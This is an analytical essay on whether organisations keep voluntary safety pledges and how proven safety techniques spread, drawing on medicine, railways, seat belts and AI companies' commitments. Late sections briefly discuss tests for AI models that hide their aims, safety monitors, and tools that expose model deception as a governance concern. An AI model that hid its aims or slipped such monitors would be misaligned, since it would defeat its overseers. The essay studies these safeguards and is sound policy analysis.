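For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked signatories which person or body had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, only one said its board had. A board would normally approve a major change in a company's purpose, so this suggests that the chief executives did not expect one. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they read the governance documents of more than 130 signatories. Two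 years after the statement, most still had guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders asked companies how they would carry out the statement, most replied that it required no changes.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, found that companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation had broken environmental and labour laws more often than others in their industries. Much of the data predates the statement, so it is better evidence of which companies signed than of how signing changed their conduct. Signatories were also unusually large, and a company with more factories has more opportunities to break the law and may attract more inspections.

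The signatories' best defence is that the statement described how they already worked. A company can treat its staff well without mentioning them in its governance guidelines, and a chief executive does not need the board's permission to describe existing policy. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy, and it cannot be refuted from the documents. But if it is true, the pledge changed nothing, and so it had no "depth", the term Downs and colleagues used for how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The statement was also too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken it.

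### Cage-free eggs

Food companies have a better record of keeping their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. From about 2015, animal welfare groups persuaded hundreds of restaurant chains, grocers and food manufacturers to commit to a deadline, often by threatening public campaigns against those that refused.

The same groups then checked whether companies kept their pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition led by The Humane League, keeps a list of the pledges and follows up with companies as their deadlines pass. In 2023 it reported that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2022. McDonald's finished switching to cage-free eggs in its American restaurants at the end of 2023, two years early.

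The coalition relies heavily on companies' own reports of their purchases, and it counts pledges rather than hens, so a small café chain can count as much as a supermarket. The US Department of Agriculture independently estimates how many hens live outside cages, which provides a check on those reports. The cage-free share rose from roughly one in eight in 2016 to about two in five in 2024. Farmers had to build new barns to make this change, so it could not have come from company reporting alone.

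Still, the department estimated that farmers would need far more cage-free hens to supply every company that had pledged. Some of the largest buyers fell behind. Kroger replaced its promise to be fully cage-free by 2025 with a weaker target for 2030, and Walmart warned that it would miss its 2025 deadline. The companies with early deadlines may also have been the ones that found the change easiest.

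Laws also helped. California has banned the sale of eggs from caged hens since 2022, and several other states have passed similar laws, so some of the new barns would have been built without any pledges. But many companies changed in places with no such law, and farmers had started converting their barns well before California's ban took effect. The pledges probably caused part of the change, though nobody has measured their effects as carefully as economists have measured those of Responsible Care.

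### What separates kept pledges from dropped ones

**The company gains from keeping the pledge, or loses little.** This condition has the most consistent support. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents, which are expensive for a company, but not pollution, which mostly harms other people. Jiang and colleagues found that companies in high-emitting industries, where cuts tend to be hardest, met fewer of their targets. However, a company that gains from keeping a pledge, or loses little, might have acted without one.

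**Having someone outside the company check the result when it is due may help companies keep their pledges.** The evidence is moderate. Animal welfare groups checked the egg pledges, but nobody systematically checked the 2020 emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues also found that fewer targets disappeared among companies whose emissions received more press coverage and in countries with a freer press. These are correlations, and companies that attract attention differ from others in many ways. Disclosure laws alone may not be enough, because more targets disappeared in countries that had them. Companies there may have preferred dropping a target to publicly missing it.

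A few cases suggest that voluntary pledges work better when someone checks the outcome itself, but no study has tested this directly. The Department of Agriculture could count hens to check the egg pledges. Outside certifiers of chemical companies looked at management systems instead, and certification had no discernible effect on emissions. AI developers' promises to carry out particular tests are more like the chemical codes than the egg pledges.

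King's first condition for a successful programme is that **someone can punish a company that breaks the pledge**. The theory behind this is strong, but the evidence is less clear. INPO's record supports it, particularly at Peach Bottom, but INPO also had the advantages of few members and little competition. Researchers detected no improvement in emissions or accidents after reforms that added a system of discipline to Responsible Care. The accident results from before those reforms also suggest that a programme can sometimes work without much threat of punishment. Punishment probably matters most when a pledge is expensive to keep.

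Without specific terms and a target date, nobody can tell whether a company kept its pledge, as the Business Roundtable statement shows. But specific terms and a date are not enough to make a company keep its pledge. The 2020 emissions targets had both, and almost a third of the companies stopped reporting on theirs.

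## How proven safety techniques spread in medicine and transport

Surgeons, railway companies and drivers have all left proven safety techniques unused for decades, although a few other techniques reached almost everyone quickly. These delays are more surprising than a company dropping a pledge that was never in its interest to keep, because anyone who wants the benefit of a working technique only has to copy it. The delays suggest that, in AI, finding alignment techniques that work and publishing the evidence may not be enough to get them adopted.

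### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

The surgeon Atul Gawande (2013), in *Slow Ideas*, compares two discoveries that transformed surgery, one of which was anaesthesia. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton used ether on a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while a surgeon cut a tumour from the man's jaw. A medical journal published a report that November. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and it was in use in most regions of the world by the following June. Within seven years, nearly every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia.

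Infection was the other great danger, and killed as many as half of the patients who had major operations. Joseph Lister found that cleaning hands and wounds with carbolic acid prevented much of it, and published his results in 1867. His recommendations took a generation to become routine. Two decades after he published, surgeons at the same Boston hospital soaked their instruments in the acid but still wore coats stiff with old blood and reused unsterilised sponges.

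Gawande gives two reasons for the difference. Pain was obvious and immediate, whereas germs were invisible and infection set in well after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's own work calmer, while carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. He rejects money as an explanation, since a lower death rate would also have attracted patients. He also rejects difficulty, because anaesthesia was difficult too. Early inhalers needed constant adjustment, and a wrong dose of chloroform could kill.

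Martin Pernick's *A Calculus of Suffering* (1985) shows that American surgeons used anaesthesia selectively for years after they accepted it. Between 1853 and 1862, surgeons at the Pennsylvania Hospital performed about a third of major amputations for fractures without it, partly because they thought it too risky for some patients.

Lister's critics also had better reasons than the story suggests. Lindsay Granshaw's *Upon This Principle I Have Based a Practice* (1992) describes how Lister kept changing his method, so surgeons had no single fixed technique to accept or reject. His figures were weak evidence by modern standards. Sixteen of his 35 amputation patients died before he introduced antisepsis and 6 of 40 died afterwards, and he thought the numbers too small for a satisfactory comparison. In 1890 he said he was ashamed that he had recommended spraying the air with carbolic acid, a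 part of his method that many surgeons had disliked.

Some delay is useful if it stops people from adopting techniques that do not work. *The spread of medical innovations*, a reply to Gawande published by Cognition and Culture, makes this point using *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), a review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. The review found 363 articles that tested an established practice, and 146 of them contradicted it. Still, a surgeon who doubted the spray could have washed his hands and changed his coat at little risk. Gawande's explanation holds up best for these simple measures.

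### Monitoring standards and malpractice costs

Anaesthesia itself remained dangerous. A tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe could starve a patient of oxygen before anyone noticed. In the mid-1980s, the nine teaching hospitals of Harvard Medical School adopted mandatory minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. The standards required an anaesthetist to stay in the room, blood pressure and heart rate to be measured regularly, and breathing and circulation to be checked continuously.

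*Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the department expected resistance and met none. The measures were affordable and every hospital could carry them out. A member of the Harvard group then took the unpublished standards to a committee of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, an account by the anaesthesia safety foundation APSF. The society issued national standards in October 1986, little more than a year after Harvard's took effect.

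Malpractice costs were a major reason for this speed. The insurer owned by Harvard's medical community led the effort because its costs were rising (Pandya, Majid and Desai, *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards*). A Kansas insurer then cut premiums by 25% for anaesthetists who agreed to follow the national standards, and a Louisiana insurer gave a 20% discount when it made pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, compulsory (APSF, *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*).

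Anaesthetists also gained as a group. Pierce's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* reports that Harvard's insurer once charged them five times its lowest premium, but later charged three times. Years later, the insurer applied the same method to training, charging anaesthetists who trained on simulated emergencies 35% less than those who did not, according to PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, a letter defending the insurer's record.

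Proof played a smaller part, since anaesthetists adopted monitoring nationally before any trial had shown that it saves lives. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government, cites a count of 11 major accidents caused by anaesthesia in over a million operations at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988. Only one happened after the standards were introduced. But the standards covered only about the last quarter of that period. Even if they had no effect, two or three accidents would have been normal, and there was roughly a one in five chance of seeing one or none. A Danish trial of pulse oximeters with more than 20,000 patients, published in 1993, found that staff detected low oxygen about 19 times as often with the device, but found no significant difference in deaths. Monitoring probably does save lives, since it is easy to see how it prevents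 suffocation.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist had stronger evidence behind it. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of 3,733 operations before eight hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals were in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

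Formal adoption followed quickly. The national safety agency told every hospital in England and Wales to use the checklist by February 2010 (*WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*), 13 months after the trial was published. Ontario made its hospitals report publicly on their use of a checklist from July 2010.

In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues then compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 Ontario hospitals introduced a checklist. The study covered about 109,000 operations before and 106,000 after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results were compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to the near-halving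 in the original trial. The hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations.

There are three main explanations for the difference.

**Poor fidelity.** The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that Ontario's teams had probably not really used the checklist, whatever they reported. Hospitals that must publish their compliance have a reason to tick every box, but ticking boxes does not itself prevent infections. *Surgical checklists* calls the evidence "overwhelmingly positive" but also says that practice sometimes fell short. *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 Ethiopian health facilities, linked use of the checklist with fewer deaths. This is weak evidence that using the checklist prevents deaths, because well-run hospitals are more likely to use it and also more likely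 to keep patients alive, and teams may skip it in the emergencies where patients are most likely to die.

**Study design.** Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements or the presence of observers could have produced part of the fall. In the study's richer hospitals, the drop in deaths was not statistically significant. Ontario's patients were already at much lower risk, and three months may be too short for surgical teams to change their habits. A Norwegian trial led by Arvid Haugen (2015) addressed some of these problems by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not significant.

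**The technique is weak.** *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one American study of 6,935 patients, the infection rate after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall infection rate hardly changed and the death rate went from 0.9% to 1%. The improvement in bowel surgery may be due to chance, since one or two outcomes will usually improve by chance when researchers test many.

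The Norwegian result suggests that the checklist can reduce complications if hospitals introduce it carefully, but its effect elsewhere is probably smaller than in the first trial. Poor fidelity probably explains part of the Ontario result, but it cannot explain every disappointing result, as Gawande's later work illustrates. His *Slow Ideas* described a plan to send mentors to hospitals in Uttar Pradesh, India, to help birth attendants follow a childbirth checklist, which he hoped would save about a thousand lives a year. In the trial, published in 2017, attendants with two months of mentoring carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% in other hospitals, but rates of death and serious complications were almost identical in the two groups. A technique can fail even after people adopt it if they leave out the parts that matter most or if patients also need help that the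 hospital cannot give.

### Couplers and brakes on American railways

In the 1880s, American railway workers usually joined two freight cars by standing between them as they met, guiding a metal link into its socket and dropping in a pin. To slow the train, they walked along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. In 1893, coupling accidents killed 433 railway employees and injured 11,277, according to *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* by the federal railway commissioner McChord (1913).

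Inventors had already produced devices that removed most of this danger. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. Passenger railways had almost completely switched to air brakes by about 1877. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that in 1889 about 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did.

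The comparison between passenger and freight trains is unusually informative because the same companies were buying the same invention in the same years. The public feared passenger wrecks and had demanded better brakes before Westinghouse offered them. Freight cars also constantly moved between railways, so a company that fitted the brakes to its own cars would see them run in trains full of other companies' cars without them. There were about a million freight cars to convert. Several western railways, which had mountain routes and shared owners, fitted the brakes to their freight cars earlier.

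The brake also had a fault on long trains. Air escaped only from the front of the pipe, so the front cars slowed first. Westinghouse corrected this in 1887 after a series of trials, and a brake suitable for long freight trains was not really available until then.

Railways had a similar coordination problem with couplers. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports that there were so many rival designs that many managers put off choosing one. Some states passed laws requiring automatic couplers, but McChord thought these laws had made matters worse, because different states ended up with different types. The trade association of car builders chose Janney's design as its standard in 1887. Even so, Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* reports that fewer than 8% of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers in 1889.

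Railways also paid little when a worker died. As Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, courts often held that employees had accepted the risks of the job. Only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

The U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* in March 1893. From 1898, a railway would pay $100 each time it broke the act's rules on couplers and brakes. A railway that had equipped enough of its own cars with brakes could refuse other companies' cars without them. The law also no longer treated injured workers as having accepted the risk simply because they kept working with illegal equipment. Regulators later moved the deadline to August 1900, because railways said they could not afford to take so many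 cars out of service during a depression.

By 1911, all 2.4 million cars and locomotives had automatic couplers, up from 0.3 million of 1.3 million in 1893. Coupling deaths and injuries per million vehicles fell by 85%, on McChord's figures. The law was only partly responsible, because railways had begun to fit the couplers after 1888, which also saved them time and let them run longer trains. At their average pace from 1889 to 1893, they would have needed about another 20 years to convert the whole fleet, though conversion would probably have sped up as more cars became compatible.

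Casualties also began to fall before the deadline. According to McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, coupling deaths among trainmen fell from 1.73 per thousand men in 1893 to 1.13 in 1894 and 0.70 in 1908. Trade was poor in 1894, and few cars can have switched to the new couplers that year. Injuries fell much more steadily, from 49 per thousand in 1893 to 35 in 1894 and 11 in 1908, which fits the gradual spread of the new couplers better.

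Congress also had to correct its own law, which required a "sufficient" number of cars in each train to have working brakes. That was too vague to enforce, so in 1903 Congress set a minimum of 50%, which regulators later raised to 85%. Federal inspectors found 312 defective cars per thousand in 1904 and 45 per thousand in 1911. Without inspection, many railways would have had the right equipment in poor condition.

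### Seat belts in the United States

The Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent. In 1967 he reported that in 28,000 Swedish accidents nobody wearing the belt had died at speeds below 60 miles per hour. From 1968, federal rules required manufacturers to fit belts in new American cars.

US government surveys in the early 1980s found that only about one in seven drivers wore seat belts. Officials had earlier required manufacturers to fit 1974 models with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year.

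In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts. Carmakers then lobbied for similar laws in other states, because the federal government had promised to drop an expensive rule on air bags and other automatic protection if enough states passed belt laws. Belt use reached about half by 1990, 71% in 2000 and 90% in 2016. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) estimated that a law raised use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if they could only add a fine after stopping the driver for something else.

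Seat belts suggest that people do not always use a safety technique, even when it is easy to use and protects them personally. A belt takes seconds to fasten and roughly halves the wearer's risk of death in a serious crash. But on almost every journey there is no crash, so the driver notices only the discomfort.

| Device | Working version | Common use | Delay | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
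| Air brakes, passenger trains | 1869 | About 1877 | 8 years | Public fear of wrecks, and control by a single railway |
| Air brakes, freight trains | 1869 (1887 for long trains) | About 1900 | 31 years (13) | A better valve, joint standards and federal law |
| Automatic couplers | 1873 | About 1900 | 27 years | A joint standard, savings and federal law |
| Three-point seat belts | 1959 | About 1990 (half of people), 2016 (90%) | 31 years, 57 years | Rules for carmakers, then state laws that police enforced |

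### Where the figure of 17 years comes from

The best-known version of the often-repeated claim that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice comes from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren (2000), in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. For nine medical procedures, they compared how widely doctors used each one with the date of the trial that established its value. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure would take 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who needed it (50 ÷ 3.2). They added about 1.4 years for writing up, accepting and indexing the original research, for a total of 17 years.

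The figure is therefore the time a procedure takes to reach half of patients, assuming its use grows steadily from zero. At the same pace, reaching 90% would take about 28 years from the trial. The figure is also an average across nine procedures, so it is a poor guide to any particular one.

Other researchers seemed to confirm the 17-year figure, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that three studies reached it while measuring different, overlapping parts of the process. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few they could compare. They concluded that existing knowledge was of limited use to anyone trying to shorten the delay.

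The delay can also vary. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked early in the pandemic whether a vaccine might take 17 months. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments had paid for factories before the trials finished, and researchers had been working on the underlying methods for decades.

### Which AI techniques would spread quickly

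In these cases, people adopted a technique fastest when they could see the benefit and shared in it. Surgeons noticed at once that anaesthesia stopped patients screaming, and anaesthetists paid lower insurance premiums. Antisepsis and seat belts, which spread more slowly, prevented harm that their users rarely saw.

Low cost helps a safety technique spread, but less than one might expect. Placing a small newborn against its mother's skin costs nothing and cuts deaths by a third, yet Gawande met a trained nurse who did not insist on it because the baby looked fine. Hospitals adopted anaesthesia even though it doubled the number of doctors they had to pay for in every operation.

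Laws brought railway couplers and seat belts into widespread use, and inspectors or police officers could see whether people had complied. Ontario could make hospitals report that they used a surgical checklist, but it could not easily check whether the surgical team was listening. A legal duty on AI developers would be similarly hard to enforce for any safeguard that depends on staff paying attention.

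By these standards, RLHF resembled anaesthesia, because users liked the results immediately. A test of whether a model is hiding its aims is closer to antisepsis. A model that passes looks the same as before, and if it fails, the developer may have to cancel a launch. Monitors also produce false alarms that bother engineers daily, while the people the monitors protect are mostly outside the company. We should expect developers to adopt such techniques slowly or partially unless something else rewards them for doing so.

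The anaesthetists' experience suggests two ways to make AI developers more likely to adopt safety techniques. Insurers could charge lower premiums to developers that use a safeguard, at least for cover against losses the developers would have to pay for. Researchers could also build tools that reveal a problem to the person who can fix it. A pulse oximeter shows that a patient's oxygen is falling before the patient turns blue. Similarly, a tool that showed engineers a model's deception as they worked might spread more easily than a rule requiring them to assume the model was deceptive.

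### Where the comparison fails

Far fewer organisations would need to adopt a safety technique in AI than in medicine or transport. The handful of frontier developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so news of a good technique could reach all of them within weeks. They would also find it easier to agree on a standard than the hundreds of companies that exchanged freight cars did. And a developer can often change its software everywhere at once, whereas the railways had to send a million cars to the workshop.

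Partial adoption, however, did much more good in these cases than it might in AI. A seat belt protects its wearer even if other drivers have none, and coupling injuries fell steadily while railways still had old cars in service. If one careless developer could cause a global disaster, 90% adoption might leave most of the danger in place. Developers may also need to adjust a technique for every new model, much as surgeons must wash their hands before every operation, whereas railways had to fit a coupler only once.

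Doctors and railway regulators could also count deaths, which eventually settled many arguments about what worked. Aldrich says the first federal accident statistics, in 1889 and 1890, helped speed up the adoption of couplers and brakes. Nobody can collect such statistics on a catastrophe that has not happened, so supporters of an alignment technique will have to rely on tests and smaller failures, which a sceptical developer can dismiss more easily.

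Time may be the most serious difference. Antisepsis took a generation to spread, and freight brakes took about 30 years. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, a technique that spread at that pace would reach most developers too late. But the slow spread also gave people time to improve the techniques. Lister gave up his spray, and Westinghouse corrected the freight brake before the law made it compulsory. If governments had forced every railway to fit the brake of 1880, they would have equipped a million cars with a device that jolted long trains. A government that required every AI developer to use today's best monitor could make a similar mistake, unless it also required them to replace the monitor when researchers found a better one.

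## What AI companies did with their safety commitments

AI companies have made their safety promises in public, often to governments, so we can compare what they promised with what they did. They have clearly kept some of these promises. People disagree about whether companies keep a promise when doing so is against their interests, for example when it would delay a model, take up a large share of their computers or let an outsider publish embarrassing findings. Critics say that companies drop or weaken such promises. When Anthropic dropped one, it argued that a promise kept by only one developer may protect nobody.

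### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The study by Wang and colleagues described earlier scored the 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024, and their average score was 53%.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), while Apple met four (13%). The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

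The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. The paper also gives 23%, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit 17%. To meet this commitment in full, a company had to show that it protected the weights against hackers, monitored for theft by its own staff and limited who could access the weights. No company showed all three, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

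A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. A company could protect its model weights well and still score zero if it published nothing about how it did so.

The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point for any constructive step, even if the company was also working against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many of the promises were so vague that two people scoring them separately disagreed roughly a quarter of the time.

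In February 2024, an outside researcher tested more directly whether companies had kept a promise to the American and British governments to accept reports of security flaws and of unsafe behaviour by their models. The researcher looked up each company's reporting procedure and tried it out by submitting test reports. Google and Nvidia each scored 20 out of 20, OpenAI, which came top in Wang and colleagues' study, scored 12, and Stability AI scored 1. A company could have scored 17 by listing an email address and answering the messages it received, but only four of the 16 entries in the researcher's table scored higher than that.

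This exercise did not depend on what companies chose to disclose, so a low score is much better evidence that a company had not done what it promised. Cost is also unlikely to explain the failures. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies knew how to publish an address when they wanted to be contacted. This neglect fits the internal view better than the competition view, because answering email would not make a developer fall behind its rivals.

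Both studies describe procedures from 2024, and companies have since replaced the models that Wang and colleagues examined. The Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments, which had never included a way to check whether companies kept them.

Some companies acted on their commitments. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in August 2024 the two companies agreed to give the institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after their release. Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing information with the government. This was a real change in conduct, but it required little of the companies because the agreements did not give the institute power to delay a release.

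### Safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This promise was much easier to check than most of those made to the White House, because it had a deadline and required a public document.

At least eight of the 16 seem to have published something by about the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety work, has a list dated 8 February 2025 that names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had signed in Seoul. METR was collecting safety policies, not checking who was late, so the list gives only a minimum. It also includes xAI, whose framework was still a draft at the time.

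At least one signatory missed the deadline by more than a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Z.ai had still not published a framework. Z.ai had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu. The index also urged the French developer Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

The publication dates are a rare clue to whether a promise changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they could keep the promise by doing what they already did. The other five on METR's list published theirs within days of the Paris deadline, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. But a company can write a framework in a few months without changing how it trains or releases models. Following the framework is harder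 when doing so would put the company at a disadvantage, and the dates don't show whether companies do.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to give the team 20% of its computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. Keeping this promise would have left OpenAI with less computing power for training and running products.

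The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. His long disagreement with the company's leaders may have biased his account, but he co-led the team and was in a good position to know what resources it received.

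That August, after Leike's criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports it as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety measures", which is a different promise from the original. Superalignment was a research project on future systems, whereas safety measures could include training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI would have done anyway.

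The amount was also ambiguous from the start. Transformer describes the promise as 20% of OpenAI's total computing power, but the original announcement said 20% of what the company had secured by then. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of what it had in mid-2023 would be about 7% of its total a year later and about 2% the year after.

Leike's account suggests that OpenAI was not keeping the original promise while he worked there. The four years had not ended, so the company could in principle have made up the shortfall later, but the team no longer existed and the computing power would have had to go to other safety work. Outsiders cannot check the promise as Altman restated it, because they would need to know how OpenAI divides its computing power and what it counts as safety.

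### The pledge to pause

A promise to stop training is probably the most demanding one a frontier developer can make. Anthropic made one in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. The policy mentioned loosening these limits only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state.

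Anthropic weakened this pledge in stages. In an October 2024 revision, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause, so without a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic would no longer stop.

Anthropic gave the reason that the competition view would predict. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the new policy, Anthropic therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

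This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had strong rivals. The company may have changed its position because it had hoped other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, and learned that they would not. The promise may also have been easy to keep while dangerous capabilities were far off, and harder to keep as they approached. Outsiders never found out whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge, because the company judged the adequacy of its own safeguards and never announced that the condition for a pause had been met.

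Other developers had already made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Meta had also weakened or abandoned a pledge to pause on its own.

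These clauses have some merit. A promise that a company would keep under some conditions is worth more than an absolute one that it would abandon the first time it was hard to keep. Agreements between rivals also usually begin with each side promising to act if the other does.

The clauses can release every company from its promise at once. Suppose four developers each promise a safeguard unless a rival goes without it. If a fifth developer has promised nothing and goes without, all four may drop the safeguard, even though each would have kept it if the others had. This would do less harm if each company first confirmed that the danger had really changed and kept its protections stronger than the rival's, as OpenAI said it would. Even then, the company that wants to be released would itself decide whether the evidence is good enough.

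A company with a weaker pledge may still hold back, as OpenAI has since done by withholding a model because of safety worries. But without a firm promise, outsiders cannot predict when a company will stop, and cannot hold it to account if it does not.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest recent assessment of AI companies is the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

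Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France failed. No company did better than a C− on existential safety, which concerns plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

The panel's main criticism was that companies' conduct lagged behind their public statements. It found that the reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on new laws. Several companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The panel wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

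Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models and sought defence partnerships. These reversals are further evidence that a company may not keep its published rules once a large customer wants something else. However, some people regard military work as compatible with safety, and a company that publishes a usage policy is not always promising to keep it unchanged.

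The index may be biased in several ways. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger control of AI, and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some panel members have also taken strong public positions. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". People who think every current approach to advanced AI is reckless will give low grades on existential safety even to a company that carries out its own plan perfectly.

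Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this affected the results, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. But a severe panel would probably lower every company's grade, so severity does not explain well why Anthropic scored so much better than Mistral. The grades are more likely to be skewed towards companies that publish a lot, because the panel can find more of their good practice. This could also be why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came top both here and in Wang and colleagues' study, so the two rankings are not fully independent evidence.

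The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's judgement, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. The index's evidence stopped on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the most important promise of the following months, which was to let outsiders see what happens inside the companies.

### Anthropic's promise to admit assessors

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded assessors. Unlike a pause, this commitment hardly slows the company, but it exposes trade secrets and lets people it does not employ publish what they find.

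In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought significant power over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* includes this account and describes the result of the negotiations.

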